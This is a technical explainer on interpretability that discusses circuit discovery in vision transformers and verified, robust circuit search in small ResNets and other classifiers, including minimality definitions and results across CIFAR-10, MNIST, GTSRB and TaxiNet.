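Both methods trace connections only one layer ahead, and neither runs the network on the selected connections alone. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Vi-CD to trace connections across multiple layers of vision transformers and run the network on only the selected ones. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches. Attention heads move information between patches, MLPs (small networks of linear layers) process each patch separately, and every head and MLP adds its output to a residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one term without changing the others.

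Vi-CD takes the replacement from a second version of the picture, in which software has cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. For a component v, the patched input is

input to v = sum over earlier components u of [ i × r_u(x) + (1 − i) × r_u(x̃) ]

where r_u is what u writes to the stream, x is the original picture and x̃ the altered one. The number i is 1 if the circuit keeps the connection from u to v, and 0 if it doesn't. The search follows the procedure that Conmy and colleagues developed for language models. It patches one connection at a time, reruns the network, and removes the connection for good if the logit of the target class barely changes.

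Żukowska and colleagues treat the inputs of all heads in a layer as one to keep the number of connections manageable. By their rules, a standard ViT-B, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 2,041 connections. Vi-CD kept fewer than 10% of them (about 200 at most), and the circuits still classified pictures of their class almost perfectly. The best competing method, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy. Vi-CD is slower because it must test every connection at least once.

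The 10% figure needs two qualifications. First, the accuracy is circuit-class accuracy, which is measured only on pictures of the target class. Second, the removed connections still carry activations from a picture with the same background. A circuit for zebras therefore only has to transmit what the zebra adds to the scene, while the other 90% of the connections supply the savannah. Patching with zeros would remove the background too and might require a larger circuit.

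Żukowska and colleagues also used circuits against misleading text, in an open version of CLIP, and ran the checks that the earlier CLIP experiment lacked. They found the connections that carry the text's effect and weakened that effect there. Before the edit, large words placed on a picture changed its label to the word in 39.1% of cases, compared with 2.8% afterward. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Editing the same number of random connections reduced the attacks far less.

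### Whether earlier vision circuits had connections

The abstract of *Seeing Through Circuits* describes earlier vision circuits as only neuron-based, meaning they show which units matter but not how information passes between them. The introduction softens this to "largely". Żukowska and colleagues cite the kernel-pruning work and cross-layer attribution, but count them as neuron-based because neither models connections explicitly, as a graph of the residual stream does. The paper does not mention Granular Concept Circuits.

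| Work | What the search keeps or removes | How far a connection reaches | Test of the connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamblin and colleagues | Single kernels | Next convolution | Runs the network on the kept kernels |
| Rajaram and colleagues | Channels, chosen by their connections | Next layer | Cuts connections between two layers |
| Kwon and colleagues | Single connections between channels | Next block | Deletes and adds connections in one block |
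| Żukowska and colleagues | Single connections between heads and MLPs | Any later component | Patches all other connections |

The stronger version of the claim is wrong. Hamblin and colleagues were already pruning kernels, which connect channels, in 2022. Kwon and colleagues accept or reject connections one at a time in both ResNets and vision transformers. The claim fits cross-layer attribution better, which scores connections but returns a set of channels. The lines in its diagrams show those scores, and the method doesn't decide which connections belong.

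Vi-CD adds a circuit of connections that can skip layers, and evidence that those connections are enough for the class. But its units are much coarser. An MLP in ViT-B contains thousands of hidden units, and a connection from the MLP does not show which of them matter. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining their approach with an analysis of single neurons.

None of the four groups has pruned the long-range connections of a ResNet in this way. ResNet50 has 16 blocks and only 153 block-level connections, so testing each one would take little compute. The channels of its last two blocks alone have about 4.2 million possible connections between them, far too many to test one by one. The ReLU after each addition also makes it harder to replace a single term of the sum at either level.

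## Removing filters one at a time with a proof of agreement

Vi-CD deletes a connection only after rerunning the network without it. Hadad and colleagues remove filters from ResNet2b in much the same way, but they replace the rerun with a mathematical proof that covers every picture in a small region around the example pictures.

### Greedy removal

The search begins with the full network as its circuit and goes through the filters once:

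1. Take the next filter, working from the last convolution back to the first.
2. Patch it, along with all the filters removed so far.
3. Check whether the circuit's output still agrees with the full network's output, within the tolerance δ.
4. If it does, leave the filter out for good. If not, put it back.

ResNet2b has 72 filters, so the search makes 72 checks. Each check tests removing one filter along with all those already removed. This keeps the search from discarding both of two filters that can substitute for each other, which can happen when each filter is scored separately.

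This search is greedy, meaning that it accepts each removal as soon as it can and never reverses one. The result can depend on the order in which it tries the filters. Suppose filters A and B add 3 and −1.5 to a logit, and the tolerance is 2. If the search tries removing A first, the logit falls by 3, so it keeps A and then removes only B. If it tries B first, it removes both, because removing A after B leaves the logit only 1.5 below its original value.

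The procedure that Vi-CD follows, which Conmy and colleagues call ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), is also greedy. It works backwards from the output too, but it removes connections instead of filters and replaces their values with those from a contrasting input. It measures the gap D between the output probabilities of the full network and the circuit, using a standard measure called KL divergence, and averages the gap over a set of examples. It drops a connection if

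D(without the connection) − D(with the connection) < τ

where τ is a threshold. This limits the damage from each removal but not the total. A thousand removals that each add 0.9τ would leave the circuit 900τ away from the network. Hadad and colleagues compare every candidate circuit directly with the full network, so the total difference on the inputs they check can't exceed δ. Conmy and colleagues also report one case in which the order of removal changed the results.

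### From three pictures to a region

For each ResNet2b circuit, Hadad and colleagues use three pictures of the same class. Their baseline runs step 3 on only those three pictures. Their method checks every picture whose numbers each differ from the original's by at most ε, which is 0.015 in their main test of changed pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to seven values within ε of its original value, which gives up to 7³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁵⁹⁶, pictures around each original. The proof also covers all the values between the steps.

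Testing only the original pictures can miss a filter that a small change to a picture would activate. Suppose a filter adds 300 × ReLU(x − 0.5) to the true-class logit, where x is the brightness of one pixel. If x is 0.495, the filter adds nothing, so the baseline removes it. If x rises by 0.015, to 0.51, the filter adds 3. The circuit lacks this contribution, so its logit differs from the network's by more than the tolerance of 2.0.

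An input-robust circuit is one that rules out such cases. Formally, a circuit C is input-robust if

‖f_C(z | C̄ = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where Z is the union of the regions around the example pictures and α is a fixed set of patching values (zeros in these experiments). The bars stand for the size of the difference, which for classifiers is the absolute difference between the two true-class logits.

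Robustness here means that the circuit keeps agreeing with the network when pixels change, even if the changes make the network misclassify the picture. The proof covers only the regions around the three pictures, and another photograph of a bird almost certainly lies outside them.

### Robustness to the patching values

The second guarantee addresses the objection that zeros are arbitrary patching values. It keeps the example picture fixed and varies the values outside the circuit instead. A circuit is patching-robust if, for each example picture x,

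‖f_C(x | C̄ = α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α in H_C̄(Z)

where H_C̄(Z) is the set of activations that the components outside the circuit can produce on pictures in Z. All the values in one α come from the same picture, so the definition does not allow arbitrary combinations.

The two guarantees can disagree about the same filter. Suppose a filter adds v(z) directly to the logit on picture z. With zero patching, a circuit that leaves out only this filter is input-robust if

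|v(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

It is patching-robust if

|v(z) − v(x)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

At a tolerance of 2, a filter that always adds 5 fails the first condition but passes the second. The search for patching-robust circuits can therefore discard filters that add an almost constant amount to the residual stream, while a search with zero patching must keep them or also remove other filters to offset the change. A filter whose contribution varies between −1.5 and 1.5 passes the first condition but can fail the second.

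The choice of Z determines how much the second guarantee means. Hadad and colleagues use the region around x itself, with ε = 0.03 for ResNet2b. The patching values come from slightly altered versions of the same picture, so a bird detector outside the circuit still outputs roughly what it would for the original bird. If the region shrank to x alone, the patched values would equal the original ones, and even an empty circuit would match the network perfectly. In one run of a later experiment that combined both guarantees, the search returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results.

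Patching-robustness in this form shows only that the circuit tolerates small variations in the other filters' values. Showing that the circuit can work without the information those filters carry would require Z to include pictures without the object, similar to Conmy's contrasting inputs for language. The definition allows such regions, but the proofs would probably be much harder.

### Joining the network and the circuit

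Verifiers are programs that prove statements about neural networks. Given a network, a region of inputs and a description of unacceptable outputs, a verifier determines whether any input in the region produces an unacceptable output. Standard verifiers take a single network, but proving agreement involves two, the full network and the circuit.

Hadad and colleagues solve this with a siamese encoding, which joins the full network and the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image, and the circuit's half has the excluded filters fixed at zero. The joined version of ResNet2b has 20 outputs, with ten logits from the full network and ten from the circuit. An output is unacceptable if the two logits for the true class differ by more than δ.

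Joining the halves also tightens the bounds. Suppose the network's logit is 4z + 4 and the circuit's is 4z + 3.5, with z between 0 and 1. The first ranges from 4 to 8 and the second from 3.5 to 7.5. A verifier that bounded them separately would have to allow for a difference of up to 4.5. With a shared input, the two 4z terms cancel, and the difference is always 0.5.

The version for patching robustness has two inputs. The example picture x goes to the circuit, and a second picture z goes to a full copy of the network. Extra wiring copies the activations of the excluded filters from the full copy into the circuit. For ResNet2b, the joined network therefore receives six colour grids instead of three. Only z varies. The verifier compares the circuit's logit with the full network's logit on x, which Hadad and colleagues compute beforehand. (For numerical reasons, they let x vary by a negligible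 0.00001.)

The proof uses three copies of the network to cover both kinds of robustness at once. One supplies the patching values, one supplies the reference logits, and the third is the circuit. The circuit must agree with the network for every combination of allowed picture and allowed set of patching values.

### What the verifier bounds

These experiments use the verifier α,β-CROWN, the leading tool in the contest that ResNet2b comes from. It calculates the largest and smallest values that the difference between the two logits could take in the region. If both lie within δ of zero, the circuit passes.

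Convolutions and additions are linear and easy to bound. A ReLU is also linear if its input stays positive or stays negative across the region. If the input can have either sign, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. For an input z between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75, which meets the ReLU at both ends. The lower line can be any αz with α between 0 and 1.

The choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the difference between the network and the circuit is

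ReLU(z) − 0.5z − 1

which ranges from −1 to 0.5. With α = 0, the lower line gives −0.5z − 1, which can be as low as −2.5. That isn't good enough to prove a tolerance of 2. With α = 0.5, the two terms in z cancel, and the lower bound becomes −1, which is exact. The verifier therefore adjusts the slopes to make the bounds as tight as it can. (This α has nothing to do with the patching values.)

If the bounds remain too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where a particular ReLU's input is negative and one where it is positive, so that the ReLU is linear in each. It repeats this procedure, known as branch and bound, until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. The β in the verifier's name refers to multipliers that include each case's condition in the calculation. A network with n uncertain ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ cases. The general problem is NP-hard,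 so no known method solves every instance efficiently.

### Timeouts and the 100% figure

Hadad and colleagues allow 45 seconds of branch and bound for each check during the search. A check ends in a proof, a counterexample or, if it times out, "unknown". An "unknown" circuit may or may not satisfy the condition.

Hadad and colleagues do not say what the search does with an unknown result. To preserve the guarantee, the search has to put the filter back. Some filters in a proved circuit may remain only because the verifier couldn't prove within 45 seconds that they could be removed. With a faster computer or a better verifier, the same search could return a smaller circuit for the same pictures. The limit also keeps the search time manageable, since 72 checks of 45 seconds take 54 minutes.

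After each search, Hadad and colleagues use the verifier again to test the circuits found by ordinary sampling. For ResNet2b, 1% of the input robustness tests timed out, compared with 31% of the patching robustness tests, which had up to 120 seconds each. They leave unresolved cases out of the comparison, so the patching results for ResNet2b cover only about two-thirds of the batches.

The proved circuits score 100% on robustness because of how the search works. It starts with the full network, which agrees with itself, and removes a filter only when the verifier proves that the smaller circuit is also valid. The final circuit is therefore always proved valid, so any network would give the same 100% if the verifier works correctly. The experiments can show how large the proved circuits are, how long they take to find and how often ordinary circuits fail the same test. For ResNet2b, the proved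 circuits were about as large as the sampled ones but took far longer to find.

### Four senses of "minimal"

A proof of agreement does not show whether every filter in the circuit is useful, since the full network would also pass. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. They take the weakest from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), who studied how hard it is to compute circuits.

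Their example is a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. Six components feed an XOR operation, which returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Two identical components therefore cancel each other out. The components are

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The second and third components cancel, as do the fourth and fifth, so the full network returns x₂. A circuit passes only if it also returns x₂ for every input.

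| Sense | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks agreement | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks agreement | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks agreement | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components agrees with the network | v₁ |

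The full network is only quasi-minimal because v₁ is essential but v₆ can go. In the second row, removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is enough. The third circuit has no removable parts at all, yet it is twice as large as the fourth. (For the first row, Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ and say that this circuit meets no stricter definition. In fact, removing any one of the five breaks it, so it is also locally minimal.)

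The last two circuits share no components. One reads x₂ directly, while the other recovers it from x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂. Both agree perfectly with the network and neither contains anything superfluous, so even a subset-minimal circuit can be just one of several explanations.

Stronger guarantees usually require more checks. Adolfi and colleagues find a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search. They put the components in order and look for a point where removing everything before it preserves agreement but removing one more component breaks it. For 72 filters, this takes at most seven checks, while the greedy search takes 72. To guarantee local minimality, Hadad and colleagues repeat the greedy search until a complete pass removes nothing, which can take up to 2,628 checks. Repeating the search can help because one removal can make another possible. In the earlier example with A and B, the first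 pass kept A and removed B, and a second pass could then remove A too.

A stronger guarantee does not always produce a smaller circuit. In the XOR network, the greedy search removes only v₆ in any order and keeps the other five. A binary search that starts removing from v₆ returns v₁, v₂ and v₃ after two checks.

### Why greedy removal can keep useless branches

Another counterexample from Hadad and colleagues is closer to a residual network. Three units compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x) and x, and the output is

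ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x = x

for inputs between 0 and 1, with zero patching and no tolerance for error. Removing the first unit gives x − ReLU(x), which is 0. Removing the second gives 2x, and removing the third gives 0. Every removal fails, so the greedy search keeps all three units, and repeating it changes nothing. The third unit alone would be enough. Adding more cancelling pairs makes the result as wasteful as one likes. With 50 pairs, the search keeps 101 units where one would do.

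The third unit resembles an identity skip, and the other two resemble branches that cancel each other out. In a real ResNet, the second branch would receive the output of the first, but the two can still cancel. Suppose the first block adds ReLU(x) to the stream x, which doubles its positive values. If the second block then subtracts half of the positive part of its input, the stream returns to x.

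| Branches kept | Stream after block 1 | Stream after block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x | x |
| Second only | x | 0.5x |
| First only | 2x | 2x |
| Neither | x | x |

The greedy search keeps both branches because it never tries the last row, in which both are removed and only the skip connections remain. Removing one branch gives a maximum error of 0.5 in one case and 1 in the other, so the search keeps both at any tolerance below 0.5.

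Scoring filters by absolute size leads to the same error with cancelling pairs. A proof of agreement does not correct this error, because the verifier checks only the removals that the search proposes. Nobody has measured how often such pairs occur in trained ResNets.

### When adding filters can't break agreement

The greedy search gets stuck here because a small circuit passes the test but a larger circuit containing it fails. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding components to a passing circuit always gives another passing circuit.

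If the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail, one greedy pass always finds a subset-minimal circuit. The search keeps a filter only if the current circuit fails without it. Every smaller circuit without that filter must then fail too. This is true of every filter in the final circuit, so removing one or more of them makes it fail.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic under three conditions:

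- The circuit must agree with the network for every picture in a region Z, combined with every set of patching values from a region Z′.
- Z′ must contain all of Z.
- The activations on Z′ must be closed under concatenation. If one group of components can produce certain values on one picture, and another group can produce certain values on a second picture, then some single picture in Z′ must produce both.

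The test of the small circuit already covered everything that can happen in the larger one. When a filter is outside the circuit, the test tries every value it can take on Z′, combined with every possible value of the others. Once the filter joins the circuit, it computes its value from the current picture, which is also in Z′, so the earlier test included that value.

The third condition is very hard to meet. In ResNet2b, the output of the first convolution determines everything that follows. If the first convolution's values come from one picture and the second block's values come from another, a single picture can produce both only if the second block gives the same values for those two pictures. Read literally, the condition therefore requires the later layers to stay constant across the whole region. Hadad and colleagues chose Z′ to contain Z in their experiment, but they do not report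 checking this condition.

Their own counterexample shows what can go wrong without it. Replace the zeros with patching values from a picture z′. A circuit with only the identity unit returns

ReLU(z′) − ReLU(z′) + z = z

and passes. Adding the first ReLU unit to the circuit changes the output to

ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′) + z

which can differ from z by as much as 1. The larger circuit fails because one unit now responds to z while its partner still has its value from z′. Testing both kinds of robustness together is therefore not enough to make the greedy search reliable.

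### Bounding the smallest possible circuit

A subset-minimal circuit need not be the smallest, as v₂ and v₄ show. Trying all 2⁷² sets of filters in ResNet2b is impossible, so Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets instead. A blocking set is a group of components, and every valid circuit must contain at least one component from each such group. With a monotonic test, a group is a blocking set if removing it from the full network breaks agreement.

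Suppose a network recognises cats with one eye detector and two redundant whisker detectors. Removing the eye detector breaks agreement, so it is a blocking set by itself. Removing only one whisker detector preserves agreement, but removing both breaks it, so the pair is another blocking set. Every valid circuit must contain the eye detector and at least one whisker detector, so the smallest possible circuit has two components.

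A hitting set contains at least one component from every blocking set the search has found, and a minimum hitting set is the smallest such set. No valid circuit can be smaller than a minimum hitting set, so if one passes the test, it is the smallest possible circuit. If it fails, the components outside it form a blocking set that the search missed.

The algorithm tries removing single components from the full network, then pairs, then triples, and skips any group that contains a blocking set it has already found. After each round, it computes a minimum hitting set and tests it. Finding a minimum hitting set is also hard in the worst case, but existing solvers are often fast enough. The verifier's checks take longer. ResNet2b has 62,268 groups of up to three filters, and checking each for 30 seconds would take almost 22 days without parallel computing.

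Hadad and colleagues ran this experiment on their small fully connected network for MNIST handwritten digits, not on a ResNet. They used 50 pictures, with one circuit per picture, groups of up to three neurons, a 30-second limit per check and 14 parallel processes. Some hitting sets passed the test themselves. No circuit from the greedy search was smaller than the hitting set for the same picture, and some were the same size, so the search reached the lower bound in those cases. But this network has no skip connections, so it has no identity path that could make a pair of cancelling branches unnecessary.

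The lower bound is also valid only if the test is monotonic. In the counterexample with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x and zero patching, removing any one of the three units breaks agreement, so the algorithm would count each unit as a blocking set and return a lower bound of three, although one unit is enough.

If a check times out, the greedy search can safely count the result as a failure and keep the filter. The hitting-set method should count only actual counterexamples as failures, because counting a timeout could create a false blocking set and make the lower bound too high.

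### How far the proofs scale

ResNet18 has 3,904 filters in its main convolutions. If checking each one took 45 seconds, a greedy search would take about two days per circuit. The main obstacle is the size of each check rather than the number of checks, since each would involve two joined copies of ResNet18 and ImageNet pictures with 49 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10. According to Hadad and colleagues, the best verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters, but those networks are much smaller than state-of-the-art models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also describes their method as limited to small models for now.

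ResNet2b may be unusually easy to verify even for its size, because its creators trained it on adversarially changed pictures. Training can also matter a lot when verifying parts of language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies small, easier-to-interpret networks that stand in for these parts, and uses a similar joined network to bound the difference between a part and its replacement. Retraining a replacement in GPT-2 with verification in mind reduced the proven bound by about 90%. A ResNet of the same size as ResNet2b but without adversarial training could need more time per check, or produce larger circuits because more checks time out.

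Language-model researchers verify larger networks by proving narrower statements. Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time because verifiers cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove which word an attention head attends to most when the inputs change slightly. They examined two heads in GPT-2 that earlier work had assigned the same role. They proved that one head kept its target under small changes on all 60 test sentences, but could prove this for the other on only one sentence. For deeper layers, their usual method relies partly on sampled error estimates, so those results are less secure than a complete proof.

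*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead makes GPT-2 easier to verify by replacing a selected mechanism with a small symbolic program. It then proves properties of the resulting three-connection circuit on 1,280 prompts, but the proof does not apply to the original GPT-2. A similar replacement in a ResNet would give a verified circuit for the modified classifier without showing how the original works.

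## How circuit size and robustness differ between datasets and tasks

Because each proof takes a lot of computation, Hadad and colleagues tested their method on four small networks. The first two are ResNet2b and the network for MNIST digits. The third is a plain convolutional network that labels photographs from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes of sign. The fourth, for the TaxiNet dataset, performs regression, meaning that it outputs a quantity instead of a label. It estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway, based on a synthetic picture. *VeriX* (2022), an earlier study of explanations backed by proofs, gives this distance in metres.

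### Results on the four networks

Hadad and colleagues searched for at least 100 circuits per dataset, using three pictures for each. In the table, "sampled" circuits come from the search that checks only those pictures, and "proved" circuits from the search that checks the whole region around them. Both searches patch with zeros, and "robust" means input-robust.

| Dataset | Sampled size | Sampled, robust | Sampled, time | Proved size | Proved, robust | Proved, time |
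|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.47 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.18 | 100% | 49.5 min |
| MNIST | 12.56 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.84 | 100% | 10.2 min |
| GTSRB | 28.91 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.59 | 100% | 16.5 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.77 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.82 | 100% | 3.0 min |

Sizes are average numbers of filters, or of neurons for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, proved circuits average 2.7 more filters than sampled ones and take about 13,000 times as long to find. On GTSRB, they average only 0.7 more, although nearly three-quarters of the sampled circuits fail the robustness test. Robustness evidently depends on which filters a circuit keeps as well as how many. For one roundabout sign, a sampled circuit with 35 filters failed the test, while a proved circuit with 26 passed.

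Hadad and colleagues examined the extra filters in one pair of CIFAR-10 circuits for a picture of a bird. The proved circuit has one more filter in the first convolution than the sampled one. On an altered version of the picture, that filter responds strongly to the area beneath the bird, where many of the pixel changes are, while the three filters that both circuits share have negative or weak outputs there. They suggest that the extra filter may stabilise the signal, but they show its output only for the altered picture, so it may respond just as strongly to that area in the original.

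Search times are a poor guide to how hard each dataset is, because ResNet2b has more components to check than the other networks, and Hadad and colleagues ran TaxiNet without the graphics card they used for the rest. The search takes about 41 seconds per component on CIFAR-10, 23 on TaxiNet, 21 on GTSRB and 18 on MNIST. The MNIST network has only 24 ReLUs, compared with 6,244 in ResNet2b, so much of the time per component is probably fixed overhead from running the verifier.

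### Sizes as fractions of the network

The networks differ too much in size for the raw counts to be comparable.

| Dataset | Components | Sampled circuit keeps | Proved circuit keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 23% | 27% |
| MNIST, by the stated total | 31 neurons | 41% | 51% |
| MNIST, by the layer sizes | 34 neurons | 37% | 47% |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 60% | 62% |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 72% | 85% |

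MNIST has two rows because Hadad and colleagues report 31 neurons in total but list layers of 13, 11 and 10, which add up to 34. The total of 34 is probably right, because it matches the percentages in their comparison of sampled and proved circuits, and layers of those sizes have exactly the 10,479 weights and biases they report.

On these figures, the residual network needs the smallest share of its components and the runway network the largest. But the percentages depend on what counts as a component. In the three convolutional networks, only filters count, and the linear layers stay in every circuit without being counted. In the MNIST network, the count includes the 24 hidden neurons and the ten output neurons. The search compares only the true-class logit, so it can remove the other nine outputs without affecting the result. An average sampled circuit of 12.56 neurons therefore contains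 the true-class output and about 11.6 hidden neurons, or 48% of the hidden neurons.

If ResNet2b's skip connection around block 1 is counted as 16 extra filters that every circuit keeps, the average sampled circuit keeps 32.47 of 88 filters, or 37%, the same percentage as on MNIST.

The design of a network also limits how small a circuit can be. TaxiNet's network has two convolutions in a row, with four filters each. If a circuit drops all the filters in either layer, its output is the same for every picture. A circuit that responds to the picture must therefore keep at least one filter in each layer, or 25% of the eight, which is more than the 23% that the average CIFAR-10 circuit keeps. In ResNet2b, a single filter in the first convolution could be enough if the skip connections still carry its channel past both blocks. Some of the gap between the two datasets may come from the skip connections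 and the number of filters rather than from how hard the tasks are.

### What differs besides the dataset

For each dataset, Hadad and colleagues used a different network and chose a separate radius ε for the pixel changes and tolerance δ for the output.

| Dataset | Network | Radius ε | Tolerance δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | First convolution and two residual blocks | 0.015 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | Three fully connected layers | 0.010 | 2.0 |
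| GTSRB | Two convolutions with pooling | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| TaxiNet | Two convolutions | 0.005 | 0.92 |

The largest radius is 15 times the smallest. The tolerances are hard to compare even where the numbers match, because a change of 2.0 may be negligible in a network with large logits but enough to change the prediction in one with small logits. TaxiNet's tolerance is the network's typical error rather than a change in logits, so a circuit's output can differ from the network's by no more than the network's output usually differs from the true value.

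Training is another confound. ResNet2b's adversarial training would tend to make its outputs less sensitive to small changes in the pixels, and its circuits may share some of that stability. Hadad and colleagues took their GTSRB network from *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), which reports ten epochs of training (passes through the training pictures) and an accuracy of 84.8% but doesn't mention adversarial training. It is also uncertain which network they used, because the two papers describe it differently. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* lists sigmoids (smooth S-shaped functions) where Hadad and colleagues list ReLUs, and gives the first linear layer 4,608 inputs instead of 2,048.

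The choice of pictures also differs. The classification circuits use only pictures that the network classified correctly, about 69% of the total for ResNet2b and 95% for the MNIST network, so the CIFAR-10 circuits are based on a more selective set. For TaxiNet, Hadad and colleagues used pictures on which the error was below 0.2.

### Changing the radius

To separate some of these effects, Hadad and colleagues varied the radius on three of the datasets while holding the tolerance fixed.

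| Dataset | Radius ε | Sampled circuits that are input-robust | Proved size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007 | 73.7% | 17.96 |
| | 0.012 | 58.1% | 18.88 |
| | 0.015 | 46.5% | 19.18 |
| MNIST | 0.005 | 46.0% | 14.51 |
| | 0.010 | 19.2% | 15.84 |
| | 0.050 | 0.0% | 28.75 |
| TaxiNet | 0.001 | 62.2% | 6.07 |
| | 0.005 | 9.5% | 6.82 |
| | 0.010 | 2.0% | 7.91 |

A larger region always makes sampled circuits less robust and proved circuits larger. The sampled search doesn't use the radius, so its circuits stay about the same size as the region grows.

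The sweep allows one fairer comparison, between CIFAR-10 and MNIST at a tolerance of 2.0. 58.1% of sampled CIFAR-10 circuits are robust at a radius of 0.012, while only 19.2% of MNIST circuits are robust at the smaller radius of 0.010. The difference in radius therefore does not explain why the CIFAR-10 circuits did better. Adversarial training, logit scale, the skip connections and the images all remain possible explanations.

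At the largest radii, the guarantee provides little information about circuits. TaxiNet's proved circuits keep an average of 7.91 of 8 filters at a radius of 0.010, so most of them are the complete network.

The MNIST result at 0.050 also shows a limit of the verifier. The circuits average 28.75 neurons, more than the 24 hidden neurons plus the true-class output, so some must contain output neurons for other classes. Removing one of those cannot change the true-class logit, so the search must have kept neurons whose removal was harmless, presumably because the verifier ran out of time before it could prove this. Some of the growth in the size of proved circuits at large radii therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs.

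Hadad and colleagues also compared the members of the two kinds of MNIST circuit. At a radius of 0.005, the proved circuit had on average 2.64 neurons that the sampled one lacked, and the sampled circuit had 0.70 that the proved one lacked. At 0.050, the figures were 16.11 and 0.13. The proved circuit therefore contains most of the sampled circuit, plus additional neurons. Calculated from these averages, intersection over union (IoU), the number of components two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them, falls from about 0.78 to 0.43.

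### Changing the tolerance and the criterion

The tolerance has a much larger effect on the size of sampled circuits. On MNIST, raising it from 0.5 to 3.0 cut the average sampled circuit from 19.72 neurons to 9.44, or from 58% to 28% of the 34 neurons. The average proved circuit fell from 22.02 neurons to 12.27. Changing the tolerance alone can therefore move a network's result from close to the GTSRB result to close to the CIFAR-10 result.

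Raising the tolerance had opposite effects on input robustness in the two datasets that Hadad and colleagues tested. On MNIST, the share of robust sampled circuits rose from 15.6% to 34.0% as the tolerance went from 0.5 to 3.0. On TaxiNet, it fell from 32.1% to 6.1% as the tolerance went from 0.5 to 1.2. A larger tolerance makes the robustness test easier, but it also lets the search remove more filters, so whether it helps depends on how much of the tolerance the search uses up. For example, if the tolerance is 1.2 and the search stops at a circuit that differs from the network by 1.1 on the original picture, a pixel change that adds only 0.2 to the difference will break the agreement.

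The output criterion, which changed the size of sampled MNIST circuits about fivefold, also affects their robustness and the size of the proved circuits.

| What the circuit must preserve | Sampled size | Sampled circuits that are input-robust | Proved size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the winning class's lead over the runner-up | 5.18 | 73.0% | 12.04 |
| The true-class logit, within 2.0 | 12.56 | 19.2% | 15.84 |
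| All ten logits, within 4.0 each | 25.55 | 6.0% | 28.11 |

Here the smallest sampled circuits are the most robust, because their criterion allows the logits to change as long as the leading class stays ahead. The first row also limits the claim by Hadad and colleagues that proved and sampled circuits are comparable in size, since under that criterion the proved circuit is more than twice as large as the sampled one.

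Part of the difference between the last two rows comes from the output neurons. The search can remove the other nine outputs when only the true-class logit counts, but when all ten count, it can remove an output only if its logit is already within 4.0 of zero. Up to nine of the 13 additional neurons in the sampled circuits could therefore be outputs, and these would not show how much hidden computation the stricter criterion needs.

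### The spread between CIFAR-10 circuits

CIFAR-10 circuits vary so much in size that their average of 16.47 filters describes individual circuits poorly. The standard deviation is 9.08, more than half the average, so circuits with 7 filters (10% of ResNet2b) and 26 filters (36%) are both within about one standard deviation of the average. On the other three datasets, the standard deviation is between 14% and 18% of the average.

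Hadad and colleagues used ten sets of three pictures for each of the ten classes, but they do not report circuit sizes by class. The spread could mean that some classes need larger circuits, or that circuits for the same class vary with the pictures. Żukowska and colleagues found evidence for both in CLIP, a different kind of network. Circuit size and stability differed between classes, and repeated searches for the same class agreed more closely as the number of pictures per search rose from 8 to 128. Hadad and colleagues used only three per circuit, which may have contributed to the spread. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the other three datasets also used three pictures and varied much less, but photographs of birds or cats may differ more from one another than handwritten digits do.

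### Why CIFAR-10 circuits grow from 16 filters to 65

In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues tested how robust circuits were to changes in the patching values, which again came from slightly altered versions of each picture. They compared circuits found by patching with zeros, circuits found by patching with average activations over 100 training pictures, and circuits with proven patching robustness.

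| Dataset | Zeros: size | Zeros: robust | Means: size | Means: robust | Proved size | Proved, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 90 min |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 12 min |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 48 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 3 min |

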